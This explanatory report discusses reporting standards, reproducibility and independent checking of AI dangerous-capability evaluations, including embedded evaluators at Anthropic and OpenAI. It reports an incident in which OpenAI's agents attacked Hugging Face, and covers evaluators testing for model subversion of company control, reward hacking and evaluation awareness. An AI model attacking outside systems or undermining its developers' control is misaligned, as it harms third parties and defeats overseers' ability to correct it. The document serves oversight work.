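- **Having an expert check the manuscript:** Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had a researcher who knew CONSORT well evaluate manuscripts at *BMJ Open* during peer review. This did improve the reports, although the trial included only 24 manuscripts.

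A checklist therefore seems to help most when someone other than the author compares it with the text.

### STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological evaluations

McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 of STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers sets of questions or tasks about chemistry and biology, but not human uplift trials or attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

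| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test concerns, the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, an example question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who or what graded the answers, how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation techniques |
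| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did and how the evaluator recruited them, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, the time available to interpret the results before release |

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. For example, a report meets the minimum for the criterion on the number of tasks if it states how many the developer used. If the developer left some tasks out, as OpenAI did when it used 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, the report must also give the original number and explain how the developer chose the subset to earn full credit. The information has to be in the report itself. A link to the paper that introduced the test doesn't count,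 because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place.

STREAM measures only how well a report describes an evaluation. A report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it gives readers enough information to see the test's flaws.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. For most of the evaluations, two of the researchers judged every criterion independently. All three then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object before finalising the results.

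Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for model graders, so normally at most 23 apply to one evaluation. Eight of these 23 were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were only partly met by any report. No report met the other seven, which included giving example questions, describing the elicitation fully and saying what evidence would disprove the conclusions.

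Individual evaluations did much worse than this combined total. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini report satisfied more than five of 19. The companies could improve by copying each other's reporting practices. For instance, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test that appeared in all three reports, but it was also the only one to leave out the scores of human experts.

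Missing details can change what a reader concludes. The virology test comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In the version OpenAI used, the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio's recommended version, published later, requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% on it while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving laboratory problems, when the easier format had probably hidden the improvement.

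The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison on the virology test was not quite fair, because the experts had taken the harder version. Knowing that a model is at least as good as an expert would probably lead to different decisions about safeguards than knowing only that it is better than the last model.

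All three reports came out before STREAM, so these results can't show whether it has changed anything. Some outside evaluators' reports from 2026 include details that STREAM requires. SecureBio states that it tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also states that the filters were off, and it gives the scores of a "representative launch candidate", so readers know the results apply to a version close to the released one.

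### Other standards, and which are binding

NIST released an initial public draft of broader guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The voluntary guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on this document and still links to its initial draft. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It does not cover how to interpret the results, and it leaves problems specific to testing agents, such as designing scaffolds and sandboxes, to other documents, including NIST's. An evaluator repeating The Last Ones could use much of its advice on elicitation,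 but would need to look elsewhere for what to record about the simulated network.

OpenAI covers agents more directly in its May 2026 playbook. It recommends that reports describe six things, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim
- the content of the tasks
- the tested system, including its reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards
- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money
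- the elicitation methods
- the checks for problems such as reward hacking, refusals and evaluation awareness, and how confirmed cases affected the score

OpenAI's list and STREAM fill many of each other's gaps. STREAM's checklist has no separate item for the token budget or for reward hacking, which matter much more when a model works through a long task than when it answers a question. OpenAI's list does not include confidence intervals, agreement between graders or human baselines.

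But neither requires the result of every run, the transcripts or the analysis code. A developer could follow both and still leave outsiders unable to recompute its score. CONSORT 2025 goes further by requiring researchers to say in trial reports where readers can find the data and code.

Unlike these standards, the EU's reproducibility requirement is backed by law. The international network notes that Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects what happened in the test and not some error in it), external validity (the result also holds in real conditions) and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* points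 out that Article 55 of the act obliges developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art.

| Standard | What it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, version 1 | Reports of chemical and biological benchmarks | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks for models and agents | No, and first published as a draft |
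| OpenAI's list | Outside evaluations of advanced models, including agents | No |
| The international network's guidance | Existing tests with automatic grading | No |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | Evaluations of models that pose systemic risks | Only on developers that sign the code |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same models | Yes |

### Which records an outsider needs

The table below matches each source of variation in a score with the records that would let someone check it. The second column lists the smallest useful set of records, which is enough to recompute the headline score, see how much it depends on decisions about individual runs, and judge whether a second result is comparable. The third column lists what a complete record would add, and the last column shows the kind of repeat that the complete record makes possible.

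| Source of variation | Smallest useful set | Complete record adds | Kind of repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact claim, the threshold, and when the evaluator chose them | The type of attacker and the resources assumed | Conceptual replication |
| Model | Exact version, test dates, reasoning setting, active safeguards | Reasoning tokens used, all other settings | Direct replication |
| Hosting and sandbox | Nothing | Hosting company, memory, time limits, a frozen copy of the sandbox | Direct replication |
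| Tasks | Number of tasks, how the evaluator selected them, changes to any published version | The tasks themselves | Direct replication |
| Prompts and scaffold | Type of scaffold, its tools, how it handles long runs | Full prompts, code, software versions, local repairs | Direct replication |
| Tuning | Time spent, and whether the team tuned on the test tasks | Every version tried and its practice score | Conceptual replication |
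| Token budget and submissions | The limits, and any feedback the model received | Tokens used before each submission | Direct replication |
| Chance | The result of every run, labelled by task | Which tasks are related | Reproduction |
| Grader | Type of grader, and its agreement with experts | Rubric or scoring code, version of any grading model | Reproduction and direct replication |
| Shortcuts, refusals and faults | Every run the evaluator excluded or rescored, with the reason | Full transcripts | Reproduction |
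| Analysis | The outcome measure and how the evaluator calculated it | A dated plan and the code | Reproduction |

The smallest set of documented details is not enough for a direct replication, because an outsider would have to guess the wording of the prompts and how much memory the sandbox had. The outsider would also need access to the model, which no report can provide.

A conceptual replication needs far fewer records to carry out. A team that knows only the claim can test it with its own tasks and scaffold. But if the results differ, the team will need most of the other records to find out why.

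The most valuable record is a file with one row for each run, and it is also one of the smallest. Each row contains a label for the task, the number of tokens used, whether the run succeeded, why it ended and any change a reviewer made to the grade. If the invented developer with 40 cyber tasks makes five runs per task, the file has 200 rows, or about 12 kilobytes of text at 60 characters per row.

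A reader could use this file to calculate pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 with their standard errors, as well as the score at half the token budget and the score without the refusals or the impossible tasks. A report that gave only "30% on 40 tasks" would allow none of this, even with a confidence interval. The developer could publish the file even if the tasks were secret, because the labels could be numbers that reveal nothing about the tasks.

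Readers who have the results can do their own analysis, so the analysis code is not part of the minimum a report has to document, but it is still worth publishing. Someone with only METR's data could have found that its published time horizons were wrong, but would have struggled to trace the error to the mistaken penalty.

The smallest set also omits transcripts, which are needed to regrade the runs, because they are long and may contain dangerous details. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reserves even in-depth descriptions of evaluation methods for trusted networks.

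### What published evaluations leave out

The largest audit of these gaps concerns academic research, not dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Lag* covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. A language model extracted details from the abstracts and from the roughly 4,800 full texts that could be processed. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the evaluation date. Of 524 papers whose main model could reason before answering, 111 (21.2%) reported whether reasoning was on or off.

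The missing dates made the audit itself less certain. It mainly aimed to measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best public model at the time of each test. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But that figure relied on estimated dates for most papers. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have inflated the gap, or researchers who report dates may tend to use newer models.

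*Frontier Lag* cites an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in leading medical journals. The audit found that 96.9% of the papers gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 15.1% gave information about randomness in the output. *Frontier Lag* also proposes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers details such as the model version, evaluation date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold.

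Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may do better than the average academic, since system cards focus on a particular model. But system cards also leave out important information, such as the token limit and the full details of elicitation. Claude Mythos Preview came with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent tests, but according to the NeurIPS paper, Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report and outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims.

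That paper proposes making disclosure a condition of publication at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning. Authors would have to list every claim that an advanced model is safe enough, below a threshold or ready for release. A benchmark score on its own would not count as a safety claim, but it would if the authors used it to argue for releasing the model. For each claim, they would state:

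- which version of the model they tested, and whether its safeguards were on
- whether they tested it offline or in real use
- which elicitation, scoring and monitoring steps they used
- what remained uncertain, such as the grader's error rate or the effect of evaluation awareness

Authors would have to provide the prompts, the rubric and the model version, and report the uncertainty of every numerical safety claim. If they could not publish the evidence for a claim, they could show it to reviewers in confidence. If they could do neither, they could mention the claim as background but not use it to show that a model was below a threshold. This rule would give authors a reason to disclose more, because the strength of their conclusion would depend on what they disclosed.

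The proposal would begin by adding five questions to the conference's existing author checklist. In the second year, a confidential panel would review at most five papers, and in the third, accepted papers would carry labels showing how far others could check them. Authors who refused to weaken an unsupported claim would face sanctions, and the conference could reject a paper outright if its authors had claimed confidentiality in bad faith.

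One objection is that AI companies don't need a conference's approval. The paper replies that these companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of new training methods, but companies publish most dangerous capability results in system cards, which a conference rule would not cover. Companies could still choose to follow the rule in their system cards, much as the paper says other conferences adopted NeurIPS's earlier reproducibility checklist.

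### What documentation costs

People who propose reporting standards tend to expect that following them will take little time. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for STREAM, found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and provide a three-page template. The NeurIPS paper estimates that answering its first question would take minutes and that writing a full list of claims could take several hours. These estimates come from the standards' designers, and a large system card may describe dozens of evaluations.

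Documenting an evaluation takes much less work if the evaluator records the details during the run. Evaluation software can save the model's name, the settings, the token counts and the full transcript with almost no staff time. A team that tries to reconstruct these details months later may find that the developer has withdrawn the model or that an update has replaced the scaffold. Comparing a model grader with experts takes much longer, because the evaluator has to hire the experts and wait for their grades. STREAM allows for this by requiring evaluators only to report whether they made such a comparison and, if so, to describe it.

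Deadlines are a more serious obstacle. SecureBio had GPT-5.5's checkpoints for eight days. McCaslin and colleagues describe internal and external teams working under intense time pressure to meet commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely. Publishing the records a month after release would ease this pressure, but by then the developer would already have acted on the result.

An evaluator can write down the claim, the threshold, the selection of tasks and the planned analysis before receiving the model, which is most of what preregistration requires. Software can record the runs, so only the reviewers' changes and the interpretation have to wait until the end. STREAM requires a report to include how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, so readers can see when that time was very short.

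A standard can also lead people to tick boxes without providing the information. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) examined 12 medical trials for which journals had required a completed checklist. Six of the 12 teams used the wrong version. Of the other six, only one submitted a checklist that fully matched the published paper. One team claimed to have explained how it kept the order of treatments secret, but wrote in the paper only that someone had picked a card blindly.

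*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found much the same in animal research. Eighteen of 250 studies from 2018 claimed to follow the ARRIVE guidelines, and none came close to following all of them. But the paper also cites evidence that reports improved when ten Nature journals made a checklist compulsory, so a requirement can sometimes work.

STREAM uses specific criteria to help prevent empty answers, including whether a report describes the question writers' expertise and states if anyone independently reviewed the answers. This makes a vague reply easier to spot than if the criterion were only that the report describe how the developer made the test. But Reed and colleagues found that deciding whether a report meets a criterion is still partly subjective, and they had to settle a few disagreements by majority vote.

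Adding up the points creates another problem, because every criterion counts equally. A report could satisfy 20 of 23 criteria, or 87%, and leave out the model version, the elicitation techniques and the number of runs. It would look excellent, but nobody could replicate the evaluation or tell how much of the model's score was due to chance. Readers should therefore check which criteria a report misses before they look at its total.

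The medical experiments suggest that an independent check would help more than a longer checklist. Before publication, a developer could ask someone outside the evaluation team to recalculate the headline score from the records. With the 200-row file, this might take an afternoon. If that person got a different score, or had to ask how the team had counted the refusals, the developer would know what was missing from the records while the people who ran the test could still supply it.

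## Who can check results that cannot be published in full

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to withhold the records others would need to check a result. Transcripts may contain dangerous instructions, and published test questions can end up in training data. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details of computing power and training as examples.

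These reasons don't justify withholding everything. Evaluators can publish the file with one row per run if they leave out anything sensitive, and they can publish test questions once they stop using them. Many trade secrets also lose their value within a few years. A developer might call a result confidential because it is embarrassing, so someone outside the company needs to see what it has withheld.

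### Four ways to check a withheld result

The table lists four arrangements, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Arrangement | What the outsider can check | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation: a third party sees the evidence and publishes its opinion | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | The company's choice of evidence and the third party's judgement |
| Transcripts shared in confidence | The grading, shortcuts, refusals and calculations | That the transcripts are complete and come from the stated model |
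| A rerun on withheld tasks | Whether new runs give a similar score | That the developer supplied the right model |
| Evaluators working inside the company | How the company chose its tests and which results it left out | The evaluators' independence, and whatever the company redacts |

METR has written several attestations about Anthropic's risk reports. For one in October 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For another, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted report. It assessed both the argument and the redactions, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.

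Attestations are more credible when reviewers are willing to disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. One problem was a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it.

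With transcripts, a reviewer can regrade individual runs. Suppose the invented developer with 40 cyber tasks has 200 transcripts, and its grader marked ten of them wrongly. A reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the developer picks the 50, it can leave out all ten. Before the review, the developer could also publish a hash of the transcript file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The reviewer could then confirm that nobody had edited the transcripts since the hash was published, but not that the file included every run.

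Only a rerun can show whether the original score was due to luck. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Outside teams tested GPT-5 with their own methods in areas including hacking and planning laboratory work. Such tests are conceptual replications. A direct replication would also require OpenAI to share its private tasks and scaffold.

If the model runs on the developer's servers, outsiders with their own secret tasks have to send the tasks there and trust the developer not to keep them. Every organisation that holds secret tasks is also another target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

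Even a perfect rerun may come too late to catch a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by testing the model alone.

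A METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its systems for monitoring its internal agents, and employees of METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

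- Evaluators should be independent of the company and have full editorial control.
- Companies should invite several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and companies should redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure even if they reach them.
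- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and a workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it can't veto their conclusions.

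A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

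These assessments concern the models' behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards. None repeats a test of biological or hacking skills, so they will not settle whether OpenAI's published capability scores are right.

The terms that METR and Transluce accepted differ from each other and from those in the letter:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | The open letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Equal to a highly privileged employee's |
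| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request the removal of any non-public information | Only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety |
| Payment | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | None that depends on the findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results about such models, but it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

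Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo can talk to employees, but it can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee mentioned that a test had gone badly and OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo would have to find the records before publishing the claim. It could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm information and how this limited its conclusions.

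Delays can matter as much as redactions, because a result that comes out after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it. In September, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if the assessor published it immediately. There is less reason to delay a capability score, unless the developer needs the time to add safeguards. A fixed deadline would prevent a company from postponing bad news indefinitely.

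METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and tokens. It relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture, a consulting company, for embedded evaluation, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

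The open letter would allow a fixed fee but rule out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the company. Even unpaid evaluators may hesitate to criticise a company that decides whether to invite them back. Several evaluators with secure funding could criticise more freely, because a company that dropped its harshest critic would have to explain why it kept the others.

### Whether access is enough

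The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up an important objection to these arrangements, which is that an evaluator may see everything inside a company but publish very little that others can examine.

METR was free to share its broad conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where a second opinion would be most useful.

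METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra considers companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and therefore thinks evaluators should produce new, concrete evidence instead of certifying those claims. If they publish it, companies can copy each other's successful methods, and scientists outside the industry can join the discussion. Readers can also tell a thorough evaluator from a lenient one, which is very hard to do from a verdict alone.

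Cotra admits that METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack fell short of this ideal. It had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code, so other researchers could not repeat the analysis exactly.

The complaint about vagueness applies less to dangerous capability evaluations. A claim that a model solves fewer than half of 40 tasks with a certain scaffold is precise enough for a reviewer to check in confidence, and readers can understand the reviewer's finding without seeing the tasks. The claim that no relevant attacker could get better results from the model is much less precise, and readers need to know what the evaluators tried in order to judge it.

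One reply to Cotra is to make companies' claims specific enough to test. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo will assess four:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

A single confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third claim. The second claim is harder to refute because OpenAI could respond to a success by questioning whether the test was realistic. It is also harder to confirm because "strong" could mean many things. Apollo can make the second claim more precise by reporting how much time and computing power it used.

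Even a specific claim can rest on evidence that readers can't see. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not solely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This explanation helps readers judge how much to trust a conclusion, but they can't reach their own without the evidence.

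According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, thinks repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. If Apollo published a test that others could run on the released model, they could check at least part of Apollo's work without entering OpenAI's offices.

A company may not act on a finding even after it is published. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. The true share without a response may be lower, because the study counted only changes that a company had publicly linked to the finding, but outsiders can't check fixes that a company doesn't announce.

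### How Many Labs could work for AI

An embedded evaluator usually provides one outside opinion. Psychologists had a similar problem with single replications, which could fail because of something unusual about the laboratory. In the Many Labs projects, many teams followed the same protocol, so they could measure how much results varied between laboratories.

For the first project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated consistently, one received weak support and two did not replicate. The results depended much more on the effect being tested than on the sample or setting.

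*Many Labs 5* (2020), by Ebersole and colleagues, tested the common explanation that replications fail because of poor protocols. The project took ten studies from the Open Science Collaboration whose original authors had raised concerns about the replication plans. Several laboratories ran each study with both the earlier replication protocol and a version revised after expert review. The revisions made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.04 with the earlier protocol and 0.05 with the revised one, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

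An AI version could address the same question about scaffolds, since improving them sometimes makes a large difference. For example, five institutes could use two stages to test the claim that a model solves fewer than half of a set of cyber tasks.

Each institute runs the same model on the same 40 tasks, five times per task, with the same scaffold, token budget and grader. Chance alone gives each institute's score a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the standard deviation of the five institutes' scores is above 3.4 points, the institutes probably differ in something the protocol failed to specify, such as the sandbox's memory. Chance alone would produce such a spread only 5% of the time. This test would miss many smaller problems. It would detect hidden differences with a standard deviation of 3 points only about half the time.

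Each team then spends three weeks building the best scaffold it can. The teams have already seen the 40 tasks, so a neutral organisation keeps another 40 secret and runs each finished scaffold on them. It also runs the shared scaffold, to show how much the tuning helped. It uses the same computers for every scaffold, so differences between the scores should come only from the scaffolds and chance.

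The average of the five scores would show what a typical skilled team can achieve, but a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on the highest score. The neutral organisation should confirm that score with a rerun.

Even if all five teams stayed below 50%, a sixth might not. If six teams are equally skilled and work independently, each has a one in six chance of getting the highest score. The chance that the first five stay below the threshold and the sixth crosses it is therefore at most one in six. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 19 teams before the new one. A few institutes can make it much more credible that a model lacks a capability, but they can't try nearly everything that attackers might.

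The study would need about 2,200 runs, not counting reruns. At $10 each, roughly what AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost, the runs would cost about $22,000. Staff would cost far more, because two engineers per team for three weeks adds up to 30 engineer-weeks on the scaffolds alone. One panel should grade all the transcripts without knowing which team produced them.

Time with the model would probably be the hardest thing to get. The developer would have to keep one version, preferably without safeguards, available to all five institutes for about six weeks. METR and SecureBio each had two weeks or less for the tests described earlier. Unless developers allow more time, such a study would have to wait until after a model's release or use a model with public weights.

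Existing joint exercises include parts of this design. For example, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes all gave one model the same mathematics test, which was similar to the first stage.

In the international network's later exercise on agents, the institutes did not compete to build the best scaffold. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) does not specify whether the three members that ran the cyber tests each ran every task or divided the tasks between them. If they divided the tasks, the results can't show whether the institutes would have agreed on the same task, because a difference between two institutes' results could come from the tasks they ran.

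OpenAI's four assessors have divided their work by subject in much the same way. If Apollo finds no subversion, Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests may make that result more or less believable, but it will not be a second search for subversion. OpenAI could get a second search by giving another team the same four claims and the same access, and withholding Apollo's results until that team had finished.
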